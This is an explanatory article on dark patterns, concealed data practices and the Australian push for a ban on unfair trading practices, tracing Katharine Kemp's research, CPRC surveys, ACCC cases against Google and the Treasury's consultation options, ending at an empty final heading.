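# Katharine Kemp on dark patterns and a ban on unfair trading practices

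## Dark patterns, Australian consumer law and the 2019 proposal for a ban

Katharine Kemp is an Associate Professor in the Faculty of Law & Justice at UNSW Sydney who works on data privacy, consumer protection and competition regulation. Her staff page, UNSW's *Associate Professor Katharine Kemp*, also lists her as a member of the research committee of the Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC), an Australian research body that campaigned for a ban on unfair trading practices. Such a ban is a general rule against unfair business conduct, including conduct that misleads nobody and falls short of what courts call unconscionable.

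Kemp came to the subject through her work on personal data. She argues that businesses obtain data about people through concealed terms and manipulative design, and that Australian law did not cover much of this conduct before Parliament passed a ban in July 2026.

### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that confuses or manipulates users, or makes it hard for them to act on their real preferences. The law firm Maddocks, in *Regulating the web*, credits the term to Harry Brignull and notes that the techniques are used to obtain either money or data. Money gets most of the attention, because people can see a hidden fee on a bank statement but may never notice that they have handed over their location history.

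Definitions of dark patterns differ on whether a design must deceive users, which matters for the law. In a 2018 paper quoted in CPRC's *Unfair Trading Practices in Digital Markets* (2020), Gray and colleagues wrote of designers who use their knowledge of human behaviour to "implement deceptive functionality that is not in the user's best interests". The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national regulator, adopted a looser test in 2021. Gilbert + Tobin (2021), another law firm, reported that the ACCC included any design that makes it "difficult for users to express their actual preferences", or that nudges them towards actions that may not be in their best interests. For example, a privacy setting at the bottom of a long menu deceives no one, but many people who would like to change it never will. Australia already had a strong rule against deceiving consumers, so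 the argument for a new rule rests largely on designs that work against users without deceiving them.

Gray and colleagues sorted dark patterns into five types. Each has a version in which the user loses data.

Nagging means interrupting people repeatedly with a request unrelated to what they are trying to do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose list appears in the Treasury's *Protecting consumers from unfair trading practices* (2023), gives the example of repeated requests to turn on location tracking. A user who doesn't want tracking has to refuse every time, because accepting once turns it on.

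Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be, to discourage people from doing it. For example, a service may be much easier to join than to leave. A user may also be able to opt in to intrusive privacy settings with one tap but have to search for the way to reverse them. The OECD uses the term "immortal accounts" for cases where users cannot easily delete their accounts.

Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that bears on the user's decision. For example, the Treasury describes an Italian case from January 2017 in which Samsung promised prizes and bonuses to people who bought certain products, but left the conditions out of its advertisements. After buying, customers had to register on a Samsung platform and agree to commercial use of their personal data before they could claim. The Italian Competition Authority fined the company €3.1 million.

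Interface interference favours one option over the others, through a pre-ticked box, a trick question or important text in faint print. The same authority fined Facebook €10 million in November 2018. It said Facebook had preselected the broadest consent to sharing users' data with outside websites and apps, and that users who reduced that consent faced significant restrictions on the network.

Forced action makes people do something extra to get or keep access to a function. For example, an app might not run until the user gives it access to their contacts, which also gives away other people's data. Gray and colleagues also classify "Privacy Zuckering" as forced action. The term, which alludes to Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, means tricking people into sharing more about themselves than they intended.

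The types overlap, and the Samsung promotion would illustrate forced action nearly as well. CPRC accepted that subtle design can nudge consumers towards decisions that benefit them, and objected to techniques that leave people materially worse off, or are likely to. That test depends on consequences, which are much harder to establish for lost privacy than for an unwanted subscription.

Preselection works because of default bias, the tendency of people to stay with the option already in place. The ACCC first encountered it as a competition problem. People tend to keep the pre-installed browser or search engine, as the law firm Allens explained in *Mandatory sector-specific codes for 'designated' digital platforms with targeted obligations*, and this makes it harder for rivals to enter the market. Default bias also affects how much data companies collect. Suppose a thousand people install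 an app and nine hundred never open its settings. Even though their preferences are the same either way, the company gets data from at least nine hundred of them if tracking is on by default and from at most a hundred if it is off.

### Notice and choice, and the existing law

Privacy regulation in Australia has relied heavily on a model called notice and choice. A firm sets out its data practices in a privacy policy and terms and conditions. The consumer accepts or goes elsewhere, and acceptance permits the firm to collect, use and share the data as described. In principle, this lets people who care about privacy protect themselves and gives firms a reason to offer better terms.

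The model depends on people reading the documents and being able to act on what they find. In a survey that CPRC commissioned in March and April 2020, 33 per cent of consumers never read privacy policies and terms, and another 35 per cent read them for only a few of the products they signed up for. Of those who had read such a document in the past year, 69 per cent had accepted the terms of at least a few products despite feeling uncomfortable about it. This is stronger evidence against the model than the low reading rates, because these people had read the terms and still did not feel they had much choice.

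Four sets of rules applied to this conduct when the ACCC examined it. Three are in the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), the national consumer protection law in Schedule 2 to the Competition and Consumer Act 2010.

- Section 18 prohibits conduct in trade that misleads or deceives consumers or is likely to do so, whether or not the business intended it.
- Section 21 prohibits unconscionable conduct, which the courts have taken to mean conduct so far outside accepted commercial norms that it offends conscience.
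- Section 23 makes a term in a standard-form contract void if it is unfair, meaning that it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, goes beyond what the supplier reasonably needs to protect its legitimate interests, and would cause detriment.
- The Privacy Act 1988 requires the organisations it covers to take reasonable steps to secure personal information, to notify people of their data practices and, in more limited circumstances, to obtain consent, which may be implied.

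Kemp would later argue at length that harmful data practices can slip between all four.

### From the 2017 review to recommendation 21

The idea of filling the gaps between these rules with a general ban predates the 2019 proposal and was not specific to digital platforms. Consumer Affairs Australia and New Zealand (CAANZ), a body of government officials responsible for consumer policy, reviewed the whole ACL and reported to ministers in 2017. It found significant interest in a general ban among the people and groups it consulted. Ministers did not adopt one, but they agreed to a regulation impact assessment, which would gather evidence on the practices, how much harm they did and whether government needed to intervene.

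The ACCC was meanwhile examining Google, Facebook and other platforms in its Digital Platforms Inquiry. Kemp and her UNSW colleague Rob Nicholls responded to the preliminary report on 1 March 2019. They focused on what they called concealed data practices, in which a platform collects and uses far more personal data than its service needs, and the privacy policy is too long, vague or confusing for an ordinary reader to discover this. In *Submission on the Digital Platforms Inquiry*, Kemp and Nicholls (2019) described what is effectively sneaking, where policies open with comforting statements about how much the company values privacy and leave the worrying terms to the fine print.

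Much of the submission concerned competition. If consumers cannot compare the privacy of different services, a company gains little by offering better privacy, and the dominant platform keeps gathering data that helps it attract advertisers. Kemp and Nicholls also disputed the "privacy paradox", the claim that people say they care about privacy but their behaviour shows they do not. They replied that behaviour reveals little about preferences when the terms are take-it-or-leave-it, the practices are hidden, and consent to necessary uses of data is bundled with consent to unnecessary ones. They seem right that such behaviour is not evidence of indifference, but their argument does not establish how much people would give up for better privacy if they had a clear choice.

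The submission does not mention a general ban on unfair practices. The closest it comes is a passage on unfair contract terms. The ACCC had proposed making such terms illegal, with penalties, when the law at the time only made them void. Kemp and Nicholls did not oppose this, but had reservations about the compliance burden on the many firms, large and small, that use standard-form contracts. They also explained why voiding a term does little for privacy. A consumer can refuse to do what an unfair term requires, but a privacy term usually gives the firm permission to do something. The consumer would probably have to go to court for a declaration that the term is unfair and an injunction against its further use, and by then the firm has already collected the data and passed it on.

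They also asked for "unbundled" consent, so that a person could agree to some uses of their data and refuse others. The ACCC's final recommendations included that requirement and another that settings relying on consent be set to "off" by default.

The final report is dated June 2019, and the government released it on 26 July. Recommendation 21 of 23 was to amend the Competition and Consumer Act to prohibit "certain unfair trading practices". Under the cautious wording reproduced in Australian Competition Law's *Digital Platforms Inquiry*, the scope should be "sufficiently defined and targeted", with legal safeguards and guidance. The ACCC left the details to the process CAANZ had already begun.

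The ACCC sounded bolder in its media release, *Holistic, dynamic reforms needed to address dominance of digital platforms*. It described a general prohibition, which its chair, Rod Sims, called "broad, flexible" and suited to fast-moving digital markets. The two descriptions are in tension, because a flexible rule can catch a manipulative design that nobody has thought of yet, while a tightly defined one lets a business know in advance whether its sign-up page is lawful. The law firm MinterEllison fairly described recommendation 21 as a "loose proposal" whose scope was unclear in its briefing for business readers, *ACCC calls for competition reforms that will impact digital platform operators*.

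The ACCC wanted the ban to cover practices it had found to be significantly harmful but which, in its words, "may not neatly fit under existing consumer laws". It attributed these practices partly to the growing volume of consumer data and to more sophisticated analysis and targeting. MinterEllison gave the example of businesses that collect and disclose consumer data without express and informed consent. The ACCC also criticised click-wrap agreements, in which a single click accepts a whole set of terms, and said that failing to meet reasonable standards of data security significantly harmed consumers. Sims complained that privacy policies give consumers "the illusion of control" while operating almost as legal waivers for the platforms.

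The ACCC's recommendation 18 proposed a privacy code just for search, social media and content aggregation services, but the ACCC did not limit its proposed ban on unfair practices to platforms because it thought the underlying causes were more widespread. In a passage of the final report that the law firm Corrs (2019) quoted, the ACCC listed those causes as information asymmetries, imbalances in bargaining power and behavioural biases, and said that they "also characterise the data practices of many other businesses beyond digital platforms". For example, a retailer can preselect a consent box just as easily as Facebook can, and a platform-only rule would prohibit the box on Facebook but allow it on the retailer's site.

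Consumer Action Law Centre, a Melbourne organisation that gives legal help to consumers, took this further in its response to the report. Consumer Action's *Final Report of ACCC Digital Platforms Inquiry* (2019) pointed to subscription traps and higher prices for loyal customers, both of which can occur without a digital platform. The organisation also doubted that more competition would help, citing a Victorian review of energy retailing that found competition had produced contracts and prices that even knowledgeable customers struggled to follow. It agreed with the ACCC that a rule should not be limited to certain sectors, but it also wanted no limit on the types of practice covered, which was more than the text of recommendation 21 offered.

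Corrs thought that if the government adopted every recommendation, the parts that went beyond global best practice could add significantly to the compliance burden on foreign firms, and some consumers might end up worse off. This objection is weaker for recommendation 21 than for some of the others, because the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Singapore already had laws against unfair trading practices.

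The government opened a 12-week consultation on the report, and Kemp made a second submission, this time alone. The UNSW notice of 12 September 2019 for Kemp's *Submission* lists recommendation 21 among the nine she responded to, along with those on unfair contract terms and privacy law, but does not include her responses. It gives her subject as the competition issues that concealed data practices raise and the degradation of consumers' privacy, the same topics she and Nicholls had covered in March. By December 2020 she was helping CPRC make the legal case for a ban, assisting with the section of its briefing on gaps in Australian law and the annex on other countries' laws.

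## Kemp's case that the law left a gap, 2019 to 2021

In her academic work, Kemp described what she called concealed data practices and explained why competition between firms does not end them. Then, with CPRC, she examined the laws that might have prohibited these practices and explained the limits of each.

### Concealed data practices

In *Concealed Data Practices and Competition Law*, Kemp (2019) wrote that concealed data practices occur when a supplier's terms protect privacy weakly and the supplier hides from consumers how far the terms go, what it does under them and what the consequences are. The definition requires both conditions, so it excludes a company that sells its customers' browsing history but makes sure they understand what that means, and a company that has an unreadable policy but collects almost nothing.

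Kemp's examples come mostly from privacy policies. One clause allowed a company to share personal information with "someone with whom we share some common commercial interest". A customer would not learn from it how many firms get the data, where they are or which laws bind them. Companies also write that they "may" disclose data, which makes something they do every day sound like a remote possibility. Many reserve a right to change the terms later and leave customers to check the website for changes. Kemp wrote a mock nutrition label in the same style to argue that nobody would accept such wording from a snack food manufacturer.

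Under terms like these, firms can combine data from many sources into a profile, track people's location when the service doesn't need it, and keep the data indefinitely. They can also trade it with data brokers, firms that collect and trade personal data, usually without dealing with the people concerned. Kemp cited a 2018 ABC report that HealthEngine, an Australian app for booking medical appointments, was selling information about patients' conditions and symptoms to law firms, which then pursued the patients with offers to run injury claims.

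Some antitrust scholars reply that free services have to use data broadly because advertising pays for them. Kemp answered that the terms do not seem to limit collection to what would pay for the service, and look more like open-ended licences. Her reading of the terms is fair, but she did not estimate how much data a free service needs, so it is hard to say how much of the collection is excessive.

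In *Concealed data practices and competition law* (2020), the journal version of the paper, Kemp said that these practices make consumers more susceptible to crime, discrimination, exclusion, manipulation and humiliation.

Every extra copy of the data increases the risk of crime because it gives thieves another place to steal it from. Kemp counted this greater vulnerability as a harm even before any theft, and compared it to medical malpractice that leaves a patient more likely to develop a disease. This is contestable, since a person whose data is merely at risk has not lost anything yet. But if the law recognised harm only after a theft, victims would often be unable to show which company's copy the thief had used.

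Discrimination and exclusion follow from profiling. A lender might estimate the risk of default from what people buy, and treat someone who buys felt pads to protect the furniture as a better risk than someone who visits a particular bar. The second customer may pay a higher interest rate or never see the offer. As an example of manipulation, Kemp quoted a 2019 ABC report about a maker of addictive painkillers that tracked people's health searches and showed them increasingly intense advertisements until they responded. People also risk humiliation when a firm collects or infers facts they would never have disclosed. The maker of an internet-connected vibrator, for example, settled a class action alleging that it had recorded intimate details of use without its customers' knowledge.

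Kemp called these costs objective, meaning they fall on people whether or not they care about privacy. She rejected the common idea that consumers "pay" for free services with their data, since nobody can say what one person's data is worth. She compared the situation to a service that makes its users install software that leaves their computers easier to hack. Whatever the company gains from the software, the service is worse for the user. The comparison works well for the risk of crime but less well for profiling, which can also get some people a cheaper price or a more useful offer. Kemp gave plenty of cases and mechanisms, many of them American, but she did not measure how often Australians suffer each harm.

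### Why firms do not compete on privacy

In the usual economic account, a dominant firm that treats its customers badly attracts rivals who treat them better. Kemp's paper develops an argument she and Nicholls had made to the ACCC, that this fails to happen when customers cannot compare how firms protect their privacy.

Suppose a large messaging service collects all the data it can and spends the advertising revenue on free video storage. A rival collects only phone numbers and earns less from advertising, so it has to charge $2 a month. Customers can see the price and the missing storage but not the difference in privacy, because both companies begin their privacy policies by saying how much they care about it. Most people stay with the large service, which gathers more data, charges advertisers more and improves its features again. Other firms learn that protecting privacy costs them revenue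 and wins them few customers, and Kemp warned that the result may be a "race to the bottom".

She described the loss of privacy as a rise in the service's "quality-adjusted price", because the customer still pays nothing but gets something worse. The harm can also spread to other markets. A retailer that has bought detailed data about its customers can use it to steer each of them towards an expensive option, when it would otherwise have had to offer a better deal.

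Kemp acknowledged that concealment is only part of the explanation. People join a messaging service because their friends are on it, so a rival with excellent privacy and clear terms would still struggle to attract users. She claims that concealment makes a difficult market harder to enter.

The paper's remedies are for competition authorities. For example, if a dominant firm buys a rival that offers better privacy, the authority should treat the loss as more serious where concealed practices have already weakened competition on privacy. Kemp noted that consumer and privacy law also needed strengthening, but did not say what a new rule should look like.

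### Whether consumers care

Kemp and Nicholls had already disputed the "privacy paradox" in their 2019 submission. In the paper, Kemp added reasons for doubting that acceptance of privacy terms shows what people want, drawing on economists' work on when choices reveal preferences. People usually "accept" passively, by leaving a default alone. The choice is complicated, they rarely find out what came of it, and the company that benefits from it presents it to them. These reasons weaken the obvious objection that rivals competing on privacy fail because few people want what they are selling.

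The economist John List later made a more careful version of the objection when he gave evidence for Google in the Federal Court of Australia case *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)* (2022). He argued that reading takes time and effort, so people who are satisfied with a service may rationally agree to a change without fully understanding it. He also said that some users do not care much about how a company combines their data, and that people who misunderstood a notice might have made the same decision if they had understood it.

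List's argument does not show that consumers are indifferent. Kemp's appeal to objective detriments does not settle the matter either, because a person who fully understood the risks might still accept them for a free map or search engine. She conceded this when she wrote that these detriments do not mean consumers should withhold their data. Her argument therefore supports rules that make the choice clear and easy more directly than it supports rules that forbid the collection.

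### Where each Australian law stops

In its December 2020 briefing, CPRC credited the analysis of gaps in Australian law to Kemp's research. The evidence of harm and the call for a ban are CPRC's own.

An example shows the gaps. Suppose the sign-up screen of a weather app says in plain type that the company will share the user's location and browsing history with 150 advertising firms. The switch that allows this is on by default. To refuse, the user has to open another page and turn off the firms one at a time.

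Everything on this screen is true, so section 18 of the ACL, which prohibits misleading conduct, is unlikely to help. CPRC wrote that exploitative data terms and unreasonably difficult opt-outs would not breach the section on their own. The section also does not usually require a firm to disclose its practices, even when they have serious consequences for the consumer.

**Unconscionable conduct.** Section 21 looks more promising, because a consumer can rely on it without having believed anything false, but the threshold is high. In *ASIC v Kobelt* (2019), which concerned the matching provision for financial services, the corporate regulator sued a storekeeper in remote South Australia. He had given Aboriginal customers credit, kept their bank cards and PINs, and withdrawn money from their accounts to pay the debts. The High Court held by four to three that this was not unconscionable. Justice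 Gageler, in the majority, required conduct that is "offensive to the conscience". Justice Keane referred to a "high level of moral obloquy", or serious moral blame, of the kind associated with victimising vulnerable people.

A switch left on and a tedious list look mild compared with those facts. CPRC pointed out that Parliament had repeatedly amended the law to get courts to take a less restrictive approach, and thought the courts were highly unlikely to change course soon. An older, judge-made doctrine of unconscionable dealing helps even less, because the consumer must have a "special disadvantage" such as illiteracy or intoxication.

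The user could argue under section 23, which covers unfair contract terms, that a weather app does not need to share browsing history and that the term permitting it is unfair. But the section applies only to terms, and much of the objection here is to where a switch is placed and how many taps it takes to refuse. Even if a court declared the term void, the 150 firms would already have the data, as Kemp had argued in 2019. CPRC added that those firms have no contract with the user, so the section does not cover what they do with the data.

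**Misuse of market power.** Section 46 of the Competition and Consumer Act applies only to firms with substantial market power, which the weather app is unlikely to have. Even against a dominant platform, the section mainly covers conduct that hinders rivals, and CPRC thought it unlikely to catch conduct that only exploits customers. German law also covers exploitation by dominant firms. In February 2019 the German competition authority limited how Facebook could combine its users' data with data from other websites, on the ground that Facebook, as a dominant firm, had imposed exploitative terms.

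The company has given notice, and it can argue that a user who left the switch on agreed, because the Privacy Act allows implied consent. A user who disagrees cannot sue directly. They have to complain to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, and can go to court only to enforce its determination. As far as CPRC knew, the regulator had sought a civil penalty only once.

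The company would probably escape all of these laws, though some more narrowly than others. A court might well doubt that silence in response to such a laborious screen amounts to consent, and Parliament could remove the doubt by requiring these settings to be off by default, as the ACCC had recommended. The analysis therefore shows a gap in the law but not that a general ban is the only way to fill it, and CPRC did not claim that it was. CPRC wanted specific rules with a general ban as a safety net, and had no firm view on how to draft the ban.

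The example also shows that Kemp's two lines of work do not fully overlap. The weather app conceals very little, so it is at most a marginal case of a concealed data practice. CPRC treated such designs separately, as practices that undermine consumer autonomy. A ban that only required companies to be candid would not change the app's screen.

### The European and American models

Kemp and Roseanna Bricknell, also of UNSW, wrote the briefing's annex on foreign laws. They argued that other jurisdictions already prohibited conduct that Australian law would be unlikely to cover.

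The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading practices and aggressive ones, such as using undue influence on a consumer. It also has a general rule that bans any practice meeting two conditions. The practice must fall short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care one can reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith. It must also materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or be likely to. For the weather app, a court would consider whether an honest business would lay out the screen this way and whether the layout leads ordinary users to share data they would otherwise have kept. The company could not answer either point by showing that every word on the screen is true. A 2019 amendment also requires traders to tell consumers when an algorithm has set a price using data about their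 behaviour.

The annex relied on the Italian cases against Samsung and Facebook. The Italian Competition Authority fined Samsung €3.1 million, including €975,000 for making customers hand over personal data to claim their reward, which it classed as an aggressive practice.

The Facebook case is weaker support than the annex suggests. Kemp and Bricknell gave €10 million as the fine for pre-selecting the broadest consent to data sharing. The judgment of the Consiglio di Stato (2021), Italy's highest administrative court, shows that the authority imposed two fines of €5 million each, only one of them for pre-selection. The other was for telling people that Facebook was free without properly explaining that it would use their data commercially.

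Facebook appealed. In January 2020 the administrative court for Lazio upheld the fine for misleading users but annulled the fine for pre-selection, according to Clifford Chance's *Italian court confirms that personal data has economic value in Facebook case* (2020). The annex, published eleven months later, does not mention the ruling. Both sides appealed, and in March 2021 the Consiglio di Stato held that Facebook's commercial use of its users' data was an unfair practice, as Parona (2024) notes. In February 2021 the competition authority, the AGCM (2021), had found that Facebook no longer claimed to be free but still did not tell new users clearly and immediately how it used their data. It fined the company another €7 million, Euronews (2021) reported.

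Facebook therefore lost most clearly on the misleading practice, the part of European law that most resembles section 18. On pre-selection, the Lazio court sided with Facebook because the setting did not by itself send data to other companies, not because pre-selection is harmless. The weather app's switch does send data, so the same reasoning would not protect it. The court also rejected Facebook's argument that consumer law cannot apply to a free service, reasoning that personal data has economic value. Without that ruling, the directive would be of little use against companies that take data instead of money.

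In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice may be unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use the section against a firm that has no contract with consumers and has told them nothing. It can therefore act against data brokers, which Australian contract-terms law does not cover.

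The weather app's owner would contest each condition, arguing that sharing a browsing history is not a substantial injury, that users could have avoided it with a few minutes of tapping, and that they get free forecasts in return. The FTC would answer that users could not reasonably avoid the injury because refusing took so much tapping. It took a similar view of ABCmouse, a children's education service whose cancellation process was so long and confusing that many customers never finished it. ABCmouse agreed to pay $10 million in a settlement that also covered misleading conduct.

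Kemp and Bricknell wrote that section 5 had produced "findings of contravention", but their American examples are settlements, allegations and a warning letter. These show what the FTC was prepared to pursue but are weaker evidence of what a court would decide. The European test also seems to suit Kemp's purposes better, because it depends on whether the trader distorted a consumer's decision. The American test requires proof of injury, and the injury from lost privacy may be small for each person and spread over millions.

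### What misleading-conduct law can reach

In April 2021, four months after the briefing, the Federal Court ruled on the ACCC's case against Google over location data. People setting up an Android phone saw a setting called "Location History". Turning it off did not stop Google from saving their location, because another setting, "Web & App Activity", also let Google do this and was on by default. The court held that Google had misled some reasonable consumers between January 2017 and December 2018. According to the ACCC, the court dismissed other allegations, including some about the purposes for which Google used the data.

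The case shows that section 18 can seriously constrain privacy settings. HSF Kramer stressed in *Key learnings from ACCC v Google (No 2) for disclosing data practices* that the court had accepted behavioural economics as a basis for findings about how people understand what they see on a screen. The court later imposed a A$60 million penalty. The ACCC estimated in *Google LLC to pay $60 million for misleading representations* that the users of 1.3 million Australian accounts may have seen one of the misleading screens.

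But Google broke the law by misleading people, not by collecting the data or leaving the setting on. If the "Location History" screen had explained that "Web & App Activity" also saved location and was already on, Google could probably have kept the same default and collected much the same data.

Kemp made this point in her article on the ruling, The Conversation's *ACCC world first*. She welcomed the decision, along with an earlier one against HealthEngine, which had admitted giving insurance brokers the non-clinical information of more than 135,000 patients without their informed consent. She warned, however, that companies could still impose "privacy-degrading terms" if they disclosed them in the fine print. Her example was an American flashlight app that tracked its users' location and shared it without telling them. In its settlement, the FTC required the developers to disclose the sharing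 in their privacy policy, but did not consider whether the sharing was legitimate. But the FTC already had its power over unfair practices when it made that settlement, so a broader law helps only if the regulator chooses to use it.

The ACCC's next case against Google was more like the weather app. From June 2016, Google had asked account holders to let it combine their personal information with their activity on other companies' websites and apps, and use the combined information for advertising. The notification had a highlighted "I AGREE" button and a link to more options. The ACCC argued that Google had designed the notification to get as many people as possible to click the button, whether or not they understood what they were agreeing to.

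Justice Yates dismissed the case in December 2022. He said that a claim of manipulation was far removed from the case the ACCC had pleaded, and that the evidence would not have persuaded him of it anyway. The ACCC's behavioural expert had applied general principles about how people make decisions, without data on how users had understood this notification, and no account holder gave evidence. Google could also point out, as the weather app could not, that it changed nothing for people who did not respond. The Federal Court did not have to decide whether a manipulative request for consent is fair, because no Australian law yet made fairness the test. Even under such a law, a regulator would need better evidence than the ACCC brought here, such as an experiment comparing what users choose on the company's screen with what they choose on a neutral one.

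## Evidence and objections during the consultations, 2021 to 2024

The ACCC lost its second case against Google partly because it had no data on how people had understood one screen. Evidence about manipulative design in general was easier to gather. CPRC had already surveyed consumers about it in 2022, and Kemp publicised the results before doing her own study.

### The 2022 survey of dark patterns

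CPRC's *Duped by Design* (2022) combined a survey with a search for examples of dark patterns. CPRC questioned 2,000 Australians between 21 and 27 April 2022 on a platform run by the polling company Ipsos, with quotas for age, gender and state or territory. It asked whether they had seen each of ten patterns, what they thought of them and what had happened as a result.

The best-known finding is that 83 per cent of respondents had experienced at least one negative consequence of a design meant to influence them. The Treasury repeated this figure a year later. It is a poor measure of harm because the consequences ranged from accidental purchases to annoyance. Annoyance was the most common in the published results, at 40 per cent.

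The narrower figures are more informative. Twenty-five per cent of respondents had shared more personal information than they wanted to, and 29 per cent had created an account they did not want. Twenty per cent had spent more than they intended, and 9 per cent had bought something by accident. On these answers, people shared data they did not want to share at least as often as they spent money they did not mean to spend, which supports Kemp's view that the debate should not be only about hidden fees.

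CPRC also found that 89 per cent recalled a website or app asking for more information than it needed to supply the product. This figure will include requests that people refused, and it relies on their own view of what the business needed.

Answers like these cannot show what a design caused, because no comparison group saw the same offer without it. Someone who remembers overspending may blame a countdown timer for a purchase they would have made anyway. The answers may also understate data sharing, because people can only report sharing that they noticed, and Kemp's main concern was sharing that they do not notice. The true figure could therefore be well above or below 25 per cent.

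CPRC described its search for examples as a randomised sweep of websites and apps. It did not publish the number of sites it checked or the share that used each pattern, so the sweep shows that these designs exist in Australia but not how common they are. Some of the designs collected personal data. One yoga business made people create an account just to see its timetable, and the fashion retailer Shein showed visitors three pop-ups in a row that encouraged them to give an email address or set up an account.

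Other examples cost people money or took up their time. Customers could join eBay's paid membership with one click after opening its page, but to cancel they had to complete four more steps after selecting "cancel membership". On 4 May 2022, the retailer Boohoo showed a timer with about 12 hours left on a sale, and it was advertising the same offer on 24 May.

On 8 June 2022, the day CPRC released the report, Kemp wrote about it in The Conversation. The accounting body CMA Australia later republished her article. She argued that the findings added to the evidence for the ACCC's proposed ban and pointed to similar laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom. She accepted that existing law covered some of these designs, but said others could have unfair consequences without breaking it.

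Kemp also stressed that people aged 18 to 28 were more likely to suffer from manipulative design, with substantial effects on their finances and privacy. The survey supports the point about finances well, since 33 per cent of that group had spent more than they intended, against 20 per cent overall. It gives much less support on privacy, where 27 per cent had shared more information than they wanted, only two points above the overall figure, which Kemp did not mention. Sampling error alone could explain that gap if the group made up about a fifth of the sample. The gap was wider for unwanted accounts, at 37 per cent against 29.

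### Fertility apps

Kemp's own study, *Your Body, Our Data* (2023), looked at one type of product in much more detail. She chose twelve of the most popular fertility apps in Australia, by downloads and active use. These apps help people track their periods, try to conceive or follow a pregnancy. Kemp read the privacy policies and the privacy claims on the developers' websites, then went through the apps' screens and settings. She used this material as a proxy for what the companies did with the data, so the study is better evidence of what they told users, and what they reserved the right to do, than of what they sent to other firms.

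The apps record when people have sex, whether they use contraception and whether they miscarry. One of them, Ovia, also had a "Health Assessment" that asked users whether they could pay their bills and whether they were afraid of being hurt at home. Kemp found three problems in how such apps handle data, and they raise different legal questions.

**Manipulative screens.** In January 2023, Pregnancy+, an app from the electronics company Philips, asked new users to choose between "Gold" and "Silver" membership. The two had identical descriptions, but Gold had three stars and Silver had one. A link labelled "What does this mean?" opened the full 5,500-word privacy notice, with a bright blue button at the bottom that selected Gold. Users had to read more than 1,100 words of the notice to find the difference. If they chose Gold, the app would also use their phone's advertising identifier, a code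 that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. Philips could then target them on Facebook, Google and Pinterest.

By 21 March the screen warned that Silver members might see irrelevant advertisements, but it still did not mention the extra tracking. Kemp linked the design to two of the dark patterns in CPRC's survey, the trick question and false hierarchy, which makes one option look better or more prominent than it should.

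**Obscure terms.** Five of the twelve apps claimed they did not or would never sell users' data, but four of them had terms further down the privacy policy that allowed the company to sell it as a business asset, alone or with the rest of the business. My Calendar, for example, said "We do not and will never sell your data", but its policy allowed it to transfer personal information in a sale of "all or any portion" of its assets.

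Kemp argued that a firm that wants to be able to transfer customer records when it is sold should state this exception next to its promise not to sell data. A company could reply that records normally go with a business when it changes hands, and that few people would call this selling data. But the buyer may be in a different line of business. Kemp noted that Labcorp, a diagnostics and drug development group, had bought the company behind Ovia.

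Some of the data collection did not involve the apps' screens. According to their policies, What to Expect and BabyCenter obtained extra information about users from data brokers, social networks and other third parties, and combined it with what the apps had collected. What to Expect could then license groups of user information to other companies and sell data collected through tracking technologies to advertisers. Kemp worked this out from a 10,693-word policy and the app's own screens, and thought it highly unlikely that an average user would discover it.

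The companies behind eleven of the twelve apps said they used some data for targeted advertising. Six said they used it for research, and none of these promised that an ethics committee would approve the work. Natural Cycles, however, left its research setting unticked, so users had to opt in. This suggests that a fertility app company can offer users a real choice and stay in business.

In 2024 Kemp wrote *Singled Out* with Chandni Gupta and M. Campbell of CPRC. UNSW describes its subject as consumers' "understanding — and misunderstanding" of data broking and data privacy. That knowledge also matters for the earlier survey, because people who do not know data brokers exist are unlikely to report them as a problem.

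### The Treasury's options

Federal, state and territory consumer ministers agreed on 9 September 2022 that the federal government would consult on a ban. The Treasury published its consultation paper in August 2023 and took submissions until 29 November. The paper covered data collection as well as subscriptions and prices. Its list of potentially unfair practices began with inducing people to agree to data collection through "concealed data practices", the phrase Kemp had used since 2019. The list also included click-wrap consents that lead to excessive tracking, and opaque targeting based on personal data.

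The Treasury set out four options without preferring any of them:

- leave the law as it was;
- widen the ban on unconscionable conduct so that courts had to consider unfairness;
- add a general ban on unfair trading practices;
- add a general ban together with bans on specific practices.

Widening the ban on unconscionable conduct would have kept the existing case law, which gives courts and businesses some guidance. But the Treasury warned that keeping the word "unconscionable" might make it hard to cover conduct that was merely unfair. A separate general ban would avoid that problem, and if specific bans were added, businesses would know that certain practices were unlawful without waiting for a court to decide.

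The paper did not settle on a definition of "unfair". One suggestion, based on the rules on contract terms, was that a practice could be unfair if the business did not reasonably need it to protect its legitimate interests and it would cause detriment, financial or otherwise. Philips would struggle to show that it needed the practice, because it is hard to see what legitimate interest required it to describe Gold and Silver identically. It could more easily dispute the detriment, since a regulator would have to explain how the extra tracking had left Gold members worse off.

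The European test is instead whether a practice distorts consumers' behaviour. The Treasury considered this much broader than the American requirement of substantial injury, but noted that it is difficult for a court to separate distortion from ordinary persuasion and to work out what consumers would have done otherwise.

The academics May Fong Cheong, Kayleen Manwaring and Mark Brady responded through the UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre at Kemp's university, each answering only for themselves. Kemp did not sign the submission. Cheong recommended the European test, which she thought would shift the law's focus from how immoral a business had been to the effect on consumers' choices. Manwaring wanted a general ban with a list of examples that regulators could update.

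On 15 November 2024 the Treasury proposed a more definite design based on the fourth option. The general ban would cover conduct that unreasonably distorts or manipulates consumers' economic decisions and causes them material detriment, or is likely to do both. Specific rules would deal with practices such as subscription traps and fees that appear late in a purchase. The Treasury also raised the practice of making online shoppers create an account and provide unnecessary information, similar to what CPRC had called a "data grab".

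This design combined the European focus on distorted decisions with a requirement of harm. The harm requirement protects businesses whose persuasion harms nobody, but it brings back the difficulty of proving what a person loses when a company tracks them. Any change to the ACL also needs the support of the federal government and four states or territories, including at least three states. Yajush Gupta (2026), in *Subscription traps and hidden fees will be banned in Australia*, gives the ban's start date as 1 July 2027, eight years after the ACCC recommended a ban.

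### Does existing law already cover the problem?

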